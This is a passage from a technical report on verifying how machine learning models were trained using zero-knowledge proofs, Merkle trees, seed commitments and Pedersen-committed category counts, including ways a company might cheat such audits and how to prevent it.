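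SHA-256, the usual choice outside proof systems, takes about 7,500 constraints per hash by their estimate, or 8.6 million for the batch. Akgül and colleagues put a training step for one attention block, a component of a language model, at a few million constraints. The comparison is rough because constraints in different proof systems are not equivalent, but if a company built its tree with SHA-256, it could easily take more work to prove the paths than to prove that part of the training.

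With Poseidon, the paths add little overhead. Akgül and colleagues found that private sampling raised the time to prove a step from 16.8 to 17.9 seconds and the proof's size from 220 to 238 kilobytes. These increases include both the hidden paths and the proofs for the limits on categories. In Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design, which is for much larger models and has yet to be built, path checks make up less than 0.1% of the projected proof work.

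The 1,152 figure leaves out the hashing of the examples themselves, which can take more computation than the paths. An example of 2,048 tokens, at 18 bits per token, fills about 147 numbers of the size used in Akgül and colleagues' proofs. If each Poseidon call takes in two of these numbers, each leaf needs about 74 calls, and the batch needs 4,736. The company can avoid some of these calls by skipping the padding in short examples. It cannot skip the text, because the hash ties the text to the leaf.

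### Accumulators, vector commitments and lookups

Cryptographers have several alternatives to the Merkle tree. ZKProof (2020), an initiative that works on standards for zero-knowledge proofs, describes an accumulator as a short value that represents a whole set. The prover can produce a proof that an element is in the set, and the verifier needs only the short value to check it. In the RSA version, the elements are prime numbers. For the set {3, 5, 7}, the accumulator is

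A = g^(3·5·7) = g¹⁰⁵ mod N

where g is a fixed public number and N is the product of two large secret primes. The evidence that 5 is in the set is w = g²¹, because w⁵ = A. For a hidden element, the prover shows in zero knowledge that it knows a pair of numbers with this relation. The evidence is a single number however large the set is.

The drawback is that anyone who knows the two prime factors of N can compute evidence for elements that are not in the set, so the insurer must not generate N itself. Benarroch and colleagues can avoid this by using a different kind of group, but proving then takes 12 seconds and checking takes 6.4 seconds.

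In their tests on a desktop computer, the RSA scheme for arbitrary elements took 309 milliseconds to prove membership, whatever the size of the set. A Merkle tree took 356 milliseconds at 16 levels and 1,135 milliseconds at 64 levels. The RSA proofs were larger (4.4 kilobytes against 192 bytes) and slower to check (31 milliseconds against 2.8 milliseconds). Proving times would be similar at the insurer's 18 levels, and the trees in this test used a hash that needs several times as many constraints as Poseidon. The schemes they tested also make the set public, so the insurer would have to publish its 200,000 salted leaves, which can stay private with a Merkle root.

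A KZG commitment, named after Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg, treats the list as the values of a polynomial. The company finds a polynomial f with f(i) equal to the i-th leaf and commits to it with one element of a mathematical group, which takes up 48 bytes on a common choice of elliptic curve. To open entry 5, it divides:

q(X) = (f(X) − ℓ₅)/(X − 5)

The division leaves no remainder only if f(5) is ℓ₅, so a commitment to q, which is also 48 bytes, is enough evidence. The public parameters come from a secret number that nobody may keep, because anyone who knows it can open any entry to any value. In practice, many parties generate the parameters together, and the result is safe if at least one of them destroys its share. Sharma's prototype derives its parameters from fixed strings in the program, which is good enough for measuring speed, but a real deployment would need to generate them jointly.

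An ordinary KZG opening reveals the entry number. Lookup arguments avoid this for many examples at once by proving that m hidden values all appear in a committed list of n entries, without showing where. Benarroch and colleagues trace the recent work on these arguments to Caulk, a system by Zapico and colleagues. The prover's work in Caulk grows with the square of m but only slowly with n. A later system, cached quotients, computes a quotient like q for every entry in advance. After that, the work for a batch depends on m and not on n.

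*Curve Trees* (Campanelli, Hall-Andersen and Kamp, 2023) replaces the hashes in the tree with commitments on elliptic curves and needs no trusted setup. According to Sharma, a proof for a list of 2⁴⁰ elements is 2.9 kilobytes and takes 40 milliseconds to check. *Curve Forests* (Campanelli, Hall-Andersen and Kamp, 2024), a follow-up for batches, roughly halves the proving time compared with separate proofs.

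| | Trust in the setup | Size of the evidence | Prover's work | Batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle tree | None for the tree itself | One hash per level, absorbed into the training proof | One hash per level | Cost grows with the batch |
| RSA accumulator | Nobody may know the factors of N | About 4.4 KB | Independent of list length | Special batch proofs of constant size |
| KZG vector commitment | Joint ceremony, parameters as long as the list | 48 bytes, entry number visible | Division of a polynomial as long as the list | Several entries can share an opening |
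| Lookup argument | Same as KZG | Short, whatever the batch size | Depends mainly on the batch, after preparation | Built for batches |
| Curve Tree | None | 2.9 KB for 2⁴⁰ entries | Grows slowly with the list | Curve Forests |

A Merkle tree with Poseidon is the sensible default for the insurer, because the insurer's list is short and fixed and the tree adds no setup that the auditor would have to trust. A lookup argument would remove the 1,152 path hashes but not the 4,736 that link the texts to their leaves, so it would save at most a fifth of the hashing. Lookups make more sense for lists of billions of short entries, especially if the training proof already relies on a KZG ceremony.

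RSA accumulators suit lists that change often, since adding an element takes the same small amount of computation however long the list is. They can also suit large batches. Benarroch and colleagues cite a result by Ozdemir and colleagues in which RSA accumulators inside a proof outperform a 20-level Merkle tree from about 600 elements upwards. A batch of 64 is too small to benefit, but proving ten steps together would cover 640 examples. *Succinct Zero-Knowledge Batch Proofs for Set Accumulators* (Campanelli, Fiore and colleagues, 2021) keeps the proof the same size for any batch. Curve Trees suit a prover who must show a few memberships in a very large list and will not accept a trusted setup.

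### Proving that an example is absent

A regulator may also give the company a list of forbidden texts, such as articles whose publishers have refused permission. The company can check its whole collection against this list once, before training. Every training example comes from the collection, so the company does not need to repeat the check at each step.

The usual method is to sort the forbidden hashes before building the tree. With hashes shortened to two digits, the list might be

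12, 27, 41, 58, 63, 70, 85, 94

To show that a text with hash 60 is not on the list, the company proves that 58 and 63 are in the tree at consecutive positions and that 60 lies between them. Because the list is sorted, 60 could not appear anywhere else. An extra entry at each end, one below and one above every possible hash, makes the same proof work for hashes such as 5 or 99, which are smaller or larger than every real entry.

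All of this happens inside the zero-knowledge proof, because revealing the two neighbours would narrow down the hash of the hidden text and help someone guess the text. The proof also has to use the plain hash of the text, because a salted leaf would never match the regulator's entry, even for an identical article. The company computes the plain hash inside the proof from the same hidden text that is in the leaf, so nobody outside sees it.

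The method fails if the list isn't sorted. Suppose the company builds the tree and moves 60 to the end, after 94. 58 and 63 are then neighbours, so the company can "prove" that a text on the list is absent. The regulator should therefore build the tree itself or recompute its root from the list.

A Merkle tree over a forbidden list of a million texts has 20 levels. Proving that an example is absent takes two paths, or 40 hashes, which makes 8 million hashes for the insurer's whole collection. A sparse Merkle tree needs one path, because every possible hash has its own place and the company only has to show that the place is empty. But with 256-bit hashes, that path has 256 levels. Benarroch and colleagues also have an RSA scheme for proving absence, which took 325 milliseconds per element in their tests.

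Deletion requests reverse the problem, because the person knows the record and the company's list is hidden. *Machine unlearning* means removing a record's influence from a trained model. In *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022), users ask a server to add or delete their data, and the server updates the model in rounds. After each round, the server commits to the new model and dataset and proves that the model was trained on that dataset. It also proves that each deleted record is absent from the dataset, and the user checks this proof against the commitment. Users need both proofs, because without the proof of training, the server could delete the record from the list and leave the model unchanged. Namazi and colleagues' system could not handle such a request, because it ties a model to a whole authorised dataset and has no proofs about single records.

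The insurer's leaves are salted and in no particular order, so the insurer would need a second tree for this. That tree would be sorted by the plain hash of each text, with a salt in each leaf to keep the contents private. The insurer would have to prove once that both trees contain the same texts and that the second is sorted. If the hashes are strictly increasing, the proof also shows that no text appears twice, which the auditor cannot tell from the salted leaves.

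Proving membership is harder when both lists are private. The bank in Sharma's example can't give its customers' records to the trainer, and plain hashes would let the trainer test guesses about them. Sharma uses zero-knowledge sets, a construction by Micali, Rabin and Kilian that lets the owner of a committed set prove whether a given element is in it without revealing anything else about the set. The bank commits to its records before training. After the trainer publishes its row commitments, the bank supplies a proof for each row, and the auditor learns which rows are also in the bank's records.

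In tests on a public dataset of credit card customers, the protocol found every record that came from the bank's part of the data and raised no false alarms. Sharma measured the membership check at 20 kilobytes and 4.5 milliseconds per record. For 200,000 records, that would be 4 gigabytes and 15 minutes.

The protocol gives up some of the trainer's privacy. The bank and the trainer must compute the same commitment for the same record, so the row commitments contain no salt, and the trainer publishes them. Anyone with a copy of a customer's record can therefore compute its commitment and check whether it is on the trainer's list, which salting would prevent.

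### Near-copies

All these methods compare exact values, so a trainer who adds one cent to every balance in Sharma's example gets different commitments, and none of the stolen records match. Removing one comma from an article has the same effect. The proof of absence is still correct, because the altered article isn't on the forbidden list.

The manifest can require the company to convert each text to a standard form before hashing it, for instance by making it lowercase and removing punctuation and extra spaces. Copies that differ only in these ways then have the same hash, but changing even one word still produces a different hash.

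To catch light editing, the company can use MinHash, a standard technique for finding duplicates in large collections. It cuts each document into short overlapping runs of words, applies a hash function to every run and keeps the smallest result. For two documents, the chance that the smallest results agree is J, the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in both together. With 100 hash functions in 20 groups of five, the chance that at least one whole group agrees is

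1 − (1 − J⁵)²⁰

A copy with J = 0.9 is almost certain to match in at least one group. At J = 0.5 the chance is 47%, and at J = 0.3 it is about 5%. The groups are exact values, so the company can still prove their absence from a sorted tree. But it now needs 20 such proofs for each example, which raises the total for its collection from 8 million path hashes to 160 million. It also has to prove that it computed the groups correctly.

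Looser matching causes false alarms, which exact hashes almost never do. Claims letters follow templates, so a harmless letter may share most of its wording with a forbidden one. The company would then be unable to prove that the forbidden letter was absent, even though it had every right to use the harmless one, and someone would have to read both to settle it. Exact hashes miss paraphrases and translations, and looser matching misses most of them too.

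## Drawing hidden batches that the trainer cannot choose

Even if every membership proof passes, the insurer could have hand-picked the 64 examples in each batch, repeatedly reused the ones it preferred, or saved certain ones for the end of the run.

### What a chosen order can do

The order of just two examples affects the result. Suppose the one-weight model from earlier starts with a weight of 0 and trains at a learning rate of 0.1 on examples A (x = 2, y = 4) and B (x = 1, y = 3). If A comes first, it moves the weight to 0.8, and B then moves it to 1.02. In the reverse order, the weight moves to 0.3 and then to 0.98.

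In general, two batches with gradients g₁ and g₂ at the starting weights w₀ lead to approximately

w₀ − η(g₁ + g₂) + η²H₂g₁

where η is the learning rate and H₂ measures how quickly the second batch's gradient changes as the weights move. Swapping the batches affects only the last term, which is −0.08 in the example if A comes first and −0.12 if B does.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, built attacks around this term. Their attacker has broken into the software that feeds data to the training program, but cannot see the model and never alters an example. The attacker trains a small model alongside the real one, ranks the examples by how badly the small model predicts them, and delivers them in an order that hinders training. The table gives accuracy on test data for two sets of small photographs and one of news stories.

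| | CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91% | 76% | 91% |
| Batches in a chosen order | 78–80% | 51–54% | 90–92% |
| Examples regrouped into chosen batches | 26–31% | 18–31% | 57–89% |

The image models in the last row reached those scores in the first epoch, while the intruder was still collecting data. After that they did little better than random guessing.

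Another of their attacks picks genuine examples whose combined gradient imitates that of a poisoned batch, much as forging does. An image network trained this way gave the attacker's chosen answer for 91% of pictures with a secret mark if the attacker could see the model, and 68% otherwise. Training on altered pictures raised the rate to 99%. An insurer that tried this would be in the stronger position, because it can see the model.

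Later experiments differ on how much the order of examples alone can affect training. LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, trained a network on modular arithmetic using 0.3% of all possible inputs. With two fixed orders, the network reached 99.5% accuracy on unseen inputs. With a fresh shuffle each epoch, the same examples gave 0.30% accuracy after 5,000 epochs, and one hostile order prevented learning. *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) tested a hostile selection at the start of training and found only a modest loss of accuracy after five epochs, when every model was still improving. The arithmetic network saw the same order hundreds of times, which gave small effects time to add up. A company that fine-tunes for one epoch has much less opportunity to build up such effects.

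A more realistic worry for a regulator is a model that performs well overall but badly for some group of customers. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained small networks 50 times with the same starting weights but different data orders, and 50 times with the same order but different starting weights. Nearly all the variation in fairness came from the order. A single epoch in a chosen order could shift accuracy between groups with little effect on overall accuracy. The most recent updates had the most influence.

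In the case closest to the insurer's, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026, *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*) fine-tuned a speech recognition model with adapters six times on the same 460 hours of speech, changing only the random seed. The error rates differed by 0.04 percentage points on test recordings similar to the training data, but by 4.68 points for Black speakers, the group that the model served worst.

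Ginjala and colleagues suspect that the order of the data caused the variation, because most of it remained when they switched off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. They could not rule out differences in hardware rounding, and the effect was much weaker with 960 hours of more varied speech. Still, a company could run the same fine-tuning six times and release whichever model suited it.

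### Public sampling

In public sampling, the company draws its batches with a pseudorandom generator G, a program that turns a short seed into a long stream of numbers that look random. The entry number of item j in step t might be

i = G(s, t, j) mod 200,000

where s is the seed. Akgül and colleagues publish the seed and the version of the sampling program alongside the dataset root, so that the auditor can repeat the draw.

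Repeating the draw does not show where the seed came from. If the company picks the seed, it can try many and publish the one whose batches it likes best. The seed should therefore come from outside the company, after the company has filed its root and manifest. A convenient source is a randomness beacon, a service that publishes a fresh random value at regular intervals.

The manifest has to specify in advance which beacon value the company will use, such as the first one after noon on 3 March. If a beacon published a value every minute, a company that could use any value from a 30-day month would have 43,200 seeds to choose from.

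### Searching for a convenient hidden seed

Private sampling draws the batches inside the zero-knowledge proof. In Akgül and colleagues' version, the generator starts from a secret seed specific to the run. The paper does not say that this seed is tied to any outside randomness. If the company picks the seed itself, it can search for one that produces the batches it wants, and nobody else will ever see the seed or the batches.

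Suppose 5% of the list has the medical tag and the company wants no medical items in its first three batches. A random batch of 64 has none with probability

0.95⁶⁴ ≈ 0.0375

and three such batches in a row have probability 0.0375³, or about 0.00005. The company would need about 19,000 trial seeds on average. Each trial involves generating at most 192 entry numbers and looking up their tags, without any training, so a laptop could finish the search in seconds. The company could equally search for seeds that keep medical items out of the last three batches, which may matter more, given what Ganesh and colleagues found about recent updates.

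Such a search soon becomes impractical. Each extra batch without medical items multiplies the work by about 27, so getting ten in a row would take about 180 trillion trials. There are roughly 10²⁵⁰ ways to pick 64 examples from 200,000, so the company cannot feasibly find a seed that produces one particular batch. The attacks by Shumailov and colleagues need detailed control of the order of the data, so they are impractical if the proof forces the batches to follow from one seed.

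The proof must show that the company used a single seed for the whole run. If the company could choose a new seed at each step, 27 tries per batch would be enough to keep medical items out, or about 83,000 tries for the 3,125 steps of an epoch. A reviewer should check that every step's proof refers to the same commitment to the seed.

The company could also train several complete models with different seeds and prove only the one it prefers. This is likely to improve headline accuracy only slightly. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured how much reporting the best of several seeds raises the AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The average gain was 0.016 with ten seeds and 0.026 with a hundred, and it nearly disappeared for datasets of 5,000 examples or more. The gain can be larger for group error rates, as the speech experiment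 showed.

This kind of search may also come to take less computation. *Estimating the Effects of Sample Training Orders for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to approximate the weights that a different training order would have produced, using quantities stored during one reference run. A company could use such estimates to screen many seeds and then train with only the most promising ones.

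Akgül and colleagues suggest running the sampler in an enclave, which would attest that the company had not modified the program. This attestation doesn't prevent the search, because the company can restart the unmodified program as often as it likes.

### Building the seed from two parts

The remedy is to make the seed depend on a random value that the company learns only after it has committed to its own part.

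1. The company picks a random secret k and files a commitment to it, together with the dataset root and the manifest's hash.
2. The auditor, or the beacon value named in the manifest, then supplies a public random value r.
3. The company combines the two bit by bit: s = k XOR r. The result has a 1 wherever k and r differ, so 1011 and 0110 give 1101.
4. Each step's proof takes the commitment and r as public inputs. It shows that s is the combination of r and the committed k, and that the entry numbers follow from s.
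5. The proof uses the binary digits of these entry numbers as the bits that put the hashes in order along the Merkle paths. The company therefore can't draw one entry and prove membership for another.

A random r makes every possible s equally likely, whatever k the company picked. The auditor knows r but not k, so it learns nothing about the draw. The company must fix k before it sees r, because otherwise it could choose the s it wanted and set k = s XOR r.

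Once the company sees r, it can still compute all its batches, abandon the run if it dislikes them, and file again. A public log would reveal 19,000 abandoned filings, but a handful might look like ordinary technical trouble. The auditor should therefore allow one value of r per manifest, require a crashed run to resume with the same seed, and ask for an explanation of every filing that never led to a proof.

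A verifiable random function is an alternative to the committed secret. For any input, the owner's secret key produces one random-looking output and a proof that anyone can check with the matching public key. The company would register its public key before r appears, then apply the function to r and the step number. The company could not choose the result, provided the function allows only one valid output per input even when keys are generated dishonestly.

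The usual proof for such a function reveals the output and therefore the batch, which is fine for batches that the company will open. For hidden batches, the company would have to check the function inside its zero-knowledge proof, and the elliptic-curve arithmetic in common versions takes many more constraints than a Poseidon hash. Private sampling is simpler with a committed k and a hash-based generator.

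### Confidential-DPproof and VeriDP

The two-part seed comes from work on differential privacy, where a trainer has an even stronger motive to tamper with the randomness, because less noise makes the model more accurate but exposes the people in the data. *Confidential-DPproof* (Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues, 2024) uses the steps above with a live auditor. The auditor signs a hash of the company's commitment and r, and the company must prove in zero knowledge that the signature is valid, so it cannot replace r with a value of its own. The batches and the noise both come from the resulting seed. The auditor must not know the seed, because anyone who knows it can compute the noise and subtract it.

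The system forms batches by shuffling the whole list and cutting it into consecutive pieces. Shamsabadi and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't quite match the usual privacy calculation, which assumes Poisson sampling, where each example enters the batch at every step by a separate flip of a biased coin. They say their protocol could switch to Poisson sampling with negligible overhead.

The switch might require more computation for the insurer. If each example were selected with a probability of 64 in 200,000, batch sizes would typically vary by about eight examples either way, and the proof would need room for the largest batch. A straightforward proof would also have to check 200,000 coin flips at every step, or 625 million per epoch. Drawing the gaps between selected entries would take less computation, with about 64 draws per step.

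In tests on CIFAR-10, the system took about 100 hours to train a model with 91% accuracy and a certified privacy loss of ε = 0.55, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. It took four hours to train one with 80% accuracy and ε = 0.18. Both models were logistic regressions on features from a network trained on public images, so they are far simpler than a language model. The commitments also rely on a key that the auditor holds, so the proof convinces only that auditor.

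VeriDP, by Abdolmaleki and colleagues, does without a live auditor so that anyone can check the proof. The company computes r itself:

r = H(Com(k) ‖ context), s = k XOR r

The context consists of the run's identifier, the step, the batch number and the dataset root. The commitment binds the company only to the k that it finally publishes. Before then, the company can compute r and s for as many values of k as it likes, so it can search for good seeds, although Abdolmaleki and colleagues argue that the commitment prevents this. The proof that the seed is unbiased assumes that k is random, but a cheating company would not pick it at random.

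The paper concedes that some risk remains in practice. It recommends logging the commitment publicly before training, adding a beacon value to the context, and allowing one proof per declared run. If the beacon value appears only after the company has logged its commitment, adding it is equivalent to using the two-part seed. Implementers should also ignore the formula in the paper's formal definition, because it hashes only public values and leaves out k, so anyone could compute the noise.

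A second gap is that the protocol for each update does not compute which examples belong in the batch. It proves that the examples are on the list and derives the noise from the seed, but the batch number goes into the hash only as a label. A company could therefore pick its batches by hand, although the privacy calculation relies on random ones. Adding a step that derives the entry numbers would close this gap.

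For an image network with 11 million parameters, proving 20 batches with VeriDP took about 86 minutes on one processor core. The final proof was about 4 kilobytes and took 5 milliseconds to check.

For some simpler models, the proof doesn't need to cover how batches were drawn. In *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization*, Bell, Thudi and colleagues (2025) consider problems whose error surface has a single lowest point. The company proves that the gradient over a fixed block of its committed data is almost zero, so its weights must be close to that point, however it reached them. It then adds noise that it generates jointly with the verifier. Checking a run on a dataset the size of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, took three hours on a laptop. The insurer can't use this method because a language model's error surface has no single lowest point.

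### One full pass over the list

Training programs often shuffle the list and go through it once per epoch instead of drawing each item independently. With independent draws, an epoch of 200,000 items would miss about 74,000 examples and use many others more than once. The number of medical items drawn would also vary, so if the list contained exactly 10,000 of them, an honest company would exceed its limit of 10,000 in about half of its epochs. A full pass uses each item once, so it always includes exactly 10,000 medical items.

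To show that it made a full pass, the company can give a permutation proof. It commits to the hidden entry numbers a₁, a₂, …, aₙ in the order of use. The auditor then sends a random number z, and the company proves that

(z − a₁)(z − a₂)…(z − aₙ) = z(z − 1)(z − 2)…(z − (n − 1))

Suppose the company used a list of four entries in the order 2, 0, 3, 1. With z = 10, the left side is 8 × 10 × 7 × 9 and the right side is 10 × 9 × 8 × 7, and both equal 5,040. If the company had used entry 2 twice and left out entry 1, the left side would be 8 × 10 × 7 × 8 = 4,480.

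If the two lists differ, the two sides can agree for at most n values of z. With numbers of about 255 bits, as in Akgül and colleagues' proofs, the chance that a wrong list passes is below 1 in 2²³⁷. The auditor must send z after the commitment, because a company that knew z could look for a wrong list with the right product. The company knows the whole order once it has the seed, so it can commit before the first step. Each step's proof then multiplies a running product by 64 new factors and passes the result to the next proof.

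A permutation proof does not show that the order was random. Two of the attacks by Shumailov and colleagues use every example exactly once per epoch, so they would pass. The company must therefore also prove that the order came from the seed. One way is to compute a pseudorandom number for each entry from the seed and sort the entries by these numbers, smallest first. If entries 0 to 3 get the numbers 71, 18, 90 and 45, the order is 1, 3, 0, 2. The company proves that the numbers come from the seed, that none in the sorted list is smaller than the one before, and that each entry appears once.

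The company can instead use a keyed permutation, a function built like a cipher that never sends two positions to the same entry. This makes the product check unnecessary. A permutation of 18-bit numbers covers 262,144 values, so the company skips results of 200,000 or higher.

When a run makes one full pass over its list, hiding the entry numbers conceals only the order, since the auditor knows that the company used every entry once. If the leaves are salted and nobody sees the intermediate weights, the company would lose little by publishing that order. Hiding the entry numbers matters more when a run uses only part of its list or repeats some entries more than others, because those choices would show which data the company found useful.

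### Opening some of the windows

A company can also alternate between private and public windows, as Akgül and colleagues do, for example by making every tenth epoch public. Outsiders can then recompute some of the batches. In their tests, the category counts from the recomputed batches matched the proofs exactly. Public windows give the auditor some protection against errors in the proof software. If the private sampler lacked one of its equations, a cheating company might pass every proof, but the auditor would see the wrong entry numbers in a public window.

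A schedule that the company knows in advance does not deter cheating, because the company can cheat only in the private windows. Whole epochs are also too long to use as windows. Akgül and colleagues trained for one epoch by default, so such a run would end before there was a tenth epoch to open.

The insurer could instead divide its 3,125 steps into 125 windows of 25 steps, each with its own secret. Before r appears, it commits to the secrets k₁ to k₁₂₅ in a small Merkle tree. The seed for window w is then

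s_w = k_w XOR H(r, w)

After the company has committed to the batches in every window, a later beacon value selects the windows it must open, each with probability 0.1. To open a window, the company reveals that window's secret with its Merkle path. The auditor recomputes the 1,600 entry numbers and compares them with the committed batches. The other windows stay hidden because their secrets are independent.

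If the company cheated in c windows, the chance that at least one of them is opened is

1 − 0.9ᶜ

which gives 10% for one window, 41% for five and 90% for 22. Random opening therefore works against a company that cheats throughout the run, but a single doctored window will probably escape. On average, the company reveals about 20,000 of its 200,000 draws. With a full pass, the windows share one shuffle and have no separate seeds, so the company would have to reveal the entry numbers themselves and prove that they match the shuffle. This check would again depend on the proof software.

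### Testing whether the proofs reveal the draw

To test whether private sampling hides the entry numbers, Akgül and colleagues trained an attack model to predict whether a given entry was in a hidden batch, using the public constants and signals from the proofs. Its AUROC was 0.500 ± 0.004, where 0.5 is chance. They also padded each step's proof time to a fixed length, because a batch of long documents might otherwise take longer to process. According to the paper, this removed the remaining timing leaks.

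The test can expose a faulty implementation, but it cannot establish secrecy, which has to come from the mathematics of the proof system. A better attack might succeed where this one failed. An average can also hide a serious leak that affects only a few records. If the proofs fully exposed 0.8% of the hidden entries and revealed nothing about the others, the AUROC would be

0.008 × 1 + 0.992 × 0.5 = 0.504

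which is still within the reported margin. For a company with medical records, those few entries might be unusually long case histories that take longer to process. The company can avoid the timing problem altogether by releasing its proofs after the run has finished.

The hash of the weights after each step could also leak information. The starting weights are public, so someone who knew 63 of the 64 examples in the first batch could guess the last one, compute the update and compare hashes. Publishing only the combined proof for a whole epoch, or adding a salt to the intermediate hashes, prevents this. The attack model worked from the proofs, not the released weights, so its result doesn't show what a membership test on the finished model could find.

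## Counting hidden examples with commitments that add up

The auditor cannot count the medical items in hidden batches, so the company has to count them and prove that it counted correctly. To enforce one fixed limit, it could carry the count through the training proof as another hidden number. Commitments that add up are more flexible, because anyone can combine the committed counts from separate steps, epochs or training sites, and the company can later prove something new about the total without going back to the examples.

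### The Pedersen commitment

Pedersen (1992), in *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing*, described the commitment that several of these systems use. It works in a group of prime order q, a set of q elements that one can multiply together without leaving the set. The powers of any element except 1 repeat after q steps. Everyone agrees on two elements, g and h. To commit to a count m, the company picks a random blinding value r and publishes

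Com(m; r) = g^m · h^r

Multiplying two commitments adds both the counts and the blinding values:

Com(m₁; r₁) · Com(m₂; r₂) = g^m₁ · h^r₁ · g^m₂ · h^r₂
= g^(m₁ + m₂) · h^(r₁ + r₂) = Com(m₁ + m₂; r₁ + r₂)

Liang and colleagues' commitment to a row of weights has the same structure, except that they write the group operation as addition.

A toy example uses g = 2 and h = 3 and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. The first batch has three medical items and blinding value 5, and the second has two medical items and blinding value 3.

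2³ · 3⁵ = 1,944, which leaves 12
2² · 3³ = 108, which leaves 16
12 · 16 = 192, which leaves 8

To open the total, the company reveals the count 5 and the blinding value 8. The auditor computes 2⁵ · 3⁸, which also leaves 8, and accepts. The auditor now knows that the two batches had five medical items between them, but not how many were in each.

Before the opening, the 8 reveals nothing about the count. The powers of 2 and 3 repeat after 11 steps in this group, so the count can be anything from 0 to 10, and for each count, exactly one blinding value produces 8.

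The commitment is binding only if nobody knows the power x for which g^x = h. In the toy group anyone can find it, because 2⁸ = 256 leaves 3. A company that knows this can open the same 8 as a total of 1 with the blinding value 3, since 2¹ · 3³ = 54 also leaves 8. Pedersen showed that anyone who can open a commitment in two ways can also calculate x:

x = (m − m′)/(r′ − r) modulo q

Real groups are much larger. A common choice has around 2²⁵² elements, and nobody knows a feasible way to find x in a group that size with an ordinary computer. The company must not choose h itself, because it could pick x first and set h = g^x. Pedersen suggests leaving the choice to a trusted party or a joint coin flip. *Bulletproofs* (Bünz, Bootle and colleagues, 2017) mentions the option of deriving such values from a public string like the digits of π.

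The counts therefore stay hidden even from an opponent with unlimited computing power, but the binding could fail one day. *Verifiable Differential Privacy* (Biswas and Cormode, 2023) points out that no commitment can be both unconditionally hiding and unconditionally binding. If a large quantum computer ever made x easy to find, the company could open old commitments to false totals, though its old counts would still be secret. A regulator who may want a total should ask for it while x is still hard to find.

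### Several categories at once

The insurer needs counts for several categories. It can use a separate commitment for each, or put them all into one vector commitment:

C = h^r · g₁^c₁ · g₂^c₂ · … · g_B^c_B

Here c₁ to c_B are the counts for B categories, and each category has its own public base. *zkDL* (2023), a system for proving neural network training, commits to whole arrays of numbers in this way. The commitment is a single group element regardless of the number of categories, and multiplying two commitments adds their counts category by category.

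Opening one category takes more work than before, because the auditor can't check it with r alone. The company reveals the medical count, and the auditor divides C by the medical base raised to that count. The company then proves in zero knowledge that it can write the result using only h and the other categories' bases.

Akgül and colleagues allow either a Pedersen or a KZG vector commitment for their counters. The KZG version needs the joint setup ceremony. It must also mix in randomness, as the formal definition in *Holding Secrets Accountable* (2024) does, because small counts are easy to guess.

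The insurer has little reason to use a vector commitment for five categories. Five separate Pedersen commitments take only 160 bytes, at 32 bytes each, and are easier to open and to combine into ratios. Vector commitments become worthwhile with hundreds of categories, such as one for each publisher.

### Building the counter

Suppose the insurer has three categories: general (0), medical (1) and finance (2). For each hidden example, the company writes down three hidden marks, m₀, m₁ and m₂, and the step's proof checks that

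each mark is 0 or 1
m₀ + m₁ + m₂ = 1
0·m₀ + 1·m₁ + 2·m₂ = the category number in the example's leaf

The first two lines ensure that exactly one category is marked, and the third ensures that the marked category matches the committed label. The signatures and inspections at the declaration stage, not these lines, check whether the label is true. Sabater, Bellet and Ramon (2020) acknowledge the same limit for their own proofs in *An Accurate, Scalable and Verifiable Protocol for Federated Differentially Private Averaging*, since nothing can force a participant to supply the right input.

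An implementation that omits the first line has a serious flaw, because whole numbers can act as fractions in modular arithmetic. Modulo 11, the number 6 acts as one half, since 6 + 6 = 12, which leaves a remainder of 1. The company could therefore give a medical example the marks 6, 0 and 6. They add up to 12, and the third line gives 2 · 6 = 12, so both results equal 1 modulo 11. Both equations hold, but the medical count doesn't increase.

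Biswas and Cormode use the same kind of marks to count survey answers. In their main protocol, every participant commits to a 0 or a 1 and proves that the value is one of the two, and the organiser adds random noise to the total before opening it. In a test with a million inputs, the addition took 0.2 seconds, while making and checking the proofs that the hidden noise values were 0 or 1 took 13.3 seconds. The insurer's marks add only 192 such checks to each step's proof, which already has millions of constraints.

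After checking the marks, the proof adds them up over the 64 examples. A batch might have 57 general items, 3 medical and 4 finance. The company commits to each of these counts with a fresh blinding value, and the proof shows that the commitments contain the right numbers. For the medical counter, call the step's commitment Cₜ. The running total T then grows by multiplication:

T₀ = 1
Tₜ = Tₜ₋₁ · Cₜ

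The value 1 is a commitment to zero with a blinding value of zero, so everyone can see that the count starts at zero. If the company supplied its own starting commitment, it could hide −2,000 in it and use 2,000 more medical items than the count would show. Each step's proof includes Tₜ₋₁ and Tₜ along with the hashes of the weights, so the company can't leave a step out of the count without also breaking the chain of updates.

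An auditor can also do the multiplication. An epoch's 3,125 commitments take up 100 kilobytes per category. If the company prefers not to publish them, the epoch's combined proof can cover the multiplication instead.

The company has to choose a new blinding value, r, for each step. If it used the same r for two steps, anyone could divide one commitment by the other to cancel the h terms, leaving g raised to the difference between the two counts. With batches of 64, that difference lies between −64 and 64, so an outsider could find it in at most 129 guesses.

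The method also works when several organisations train a model together. In Sabater and colleagues' protocol, participants compute an average of private numbers and publish Pedersen commitments on a public board, where anyone can check the sums. Each participant also proves that its number lies in the allowed range, because one wildly false number could otherwise shift the average. In Akgül and colleagues' design, a shared manifest sets limits across all the participants in such a run. If ten hospitals each publish a commitment to their medical count, the product of these commitments is a commitment to the joint count, and no hospital has to reveal its own count to the others.

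A counter can also track other quantities. Akgül and colleagues suggest counting toxic text, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues keep running totals of computation.

### The quota condition

Akgül and colleagues write the limits for all categories in one line:

Σ M eₜ ≤ γ, summed over the steps t of one epoch

The selection vector eₜ has one entry for every example on the list, which is 1 if step t used the example and 0 if it did not. M is a table with a row for each category and a column for each example, and it has a 1 wherever the example belongs to the category. Multiplying M by eₜ gives the number of examples that the step used from each category. γ contains one limit per category, and the ≤ sign means that each category's count must be no greater than its own limit.

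With four examples of which only the third is medical, the table is

| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 |
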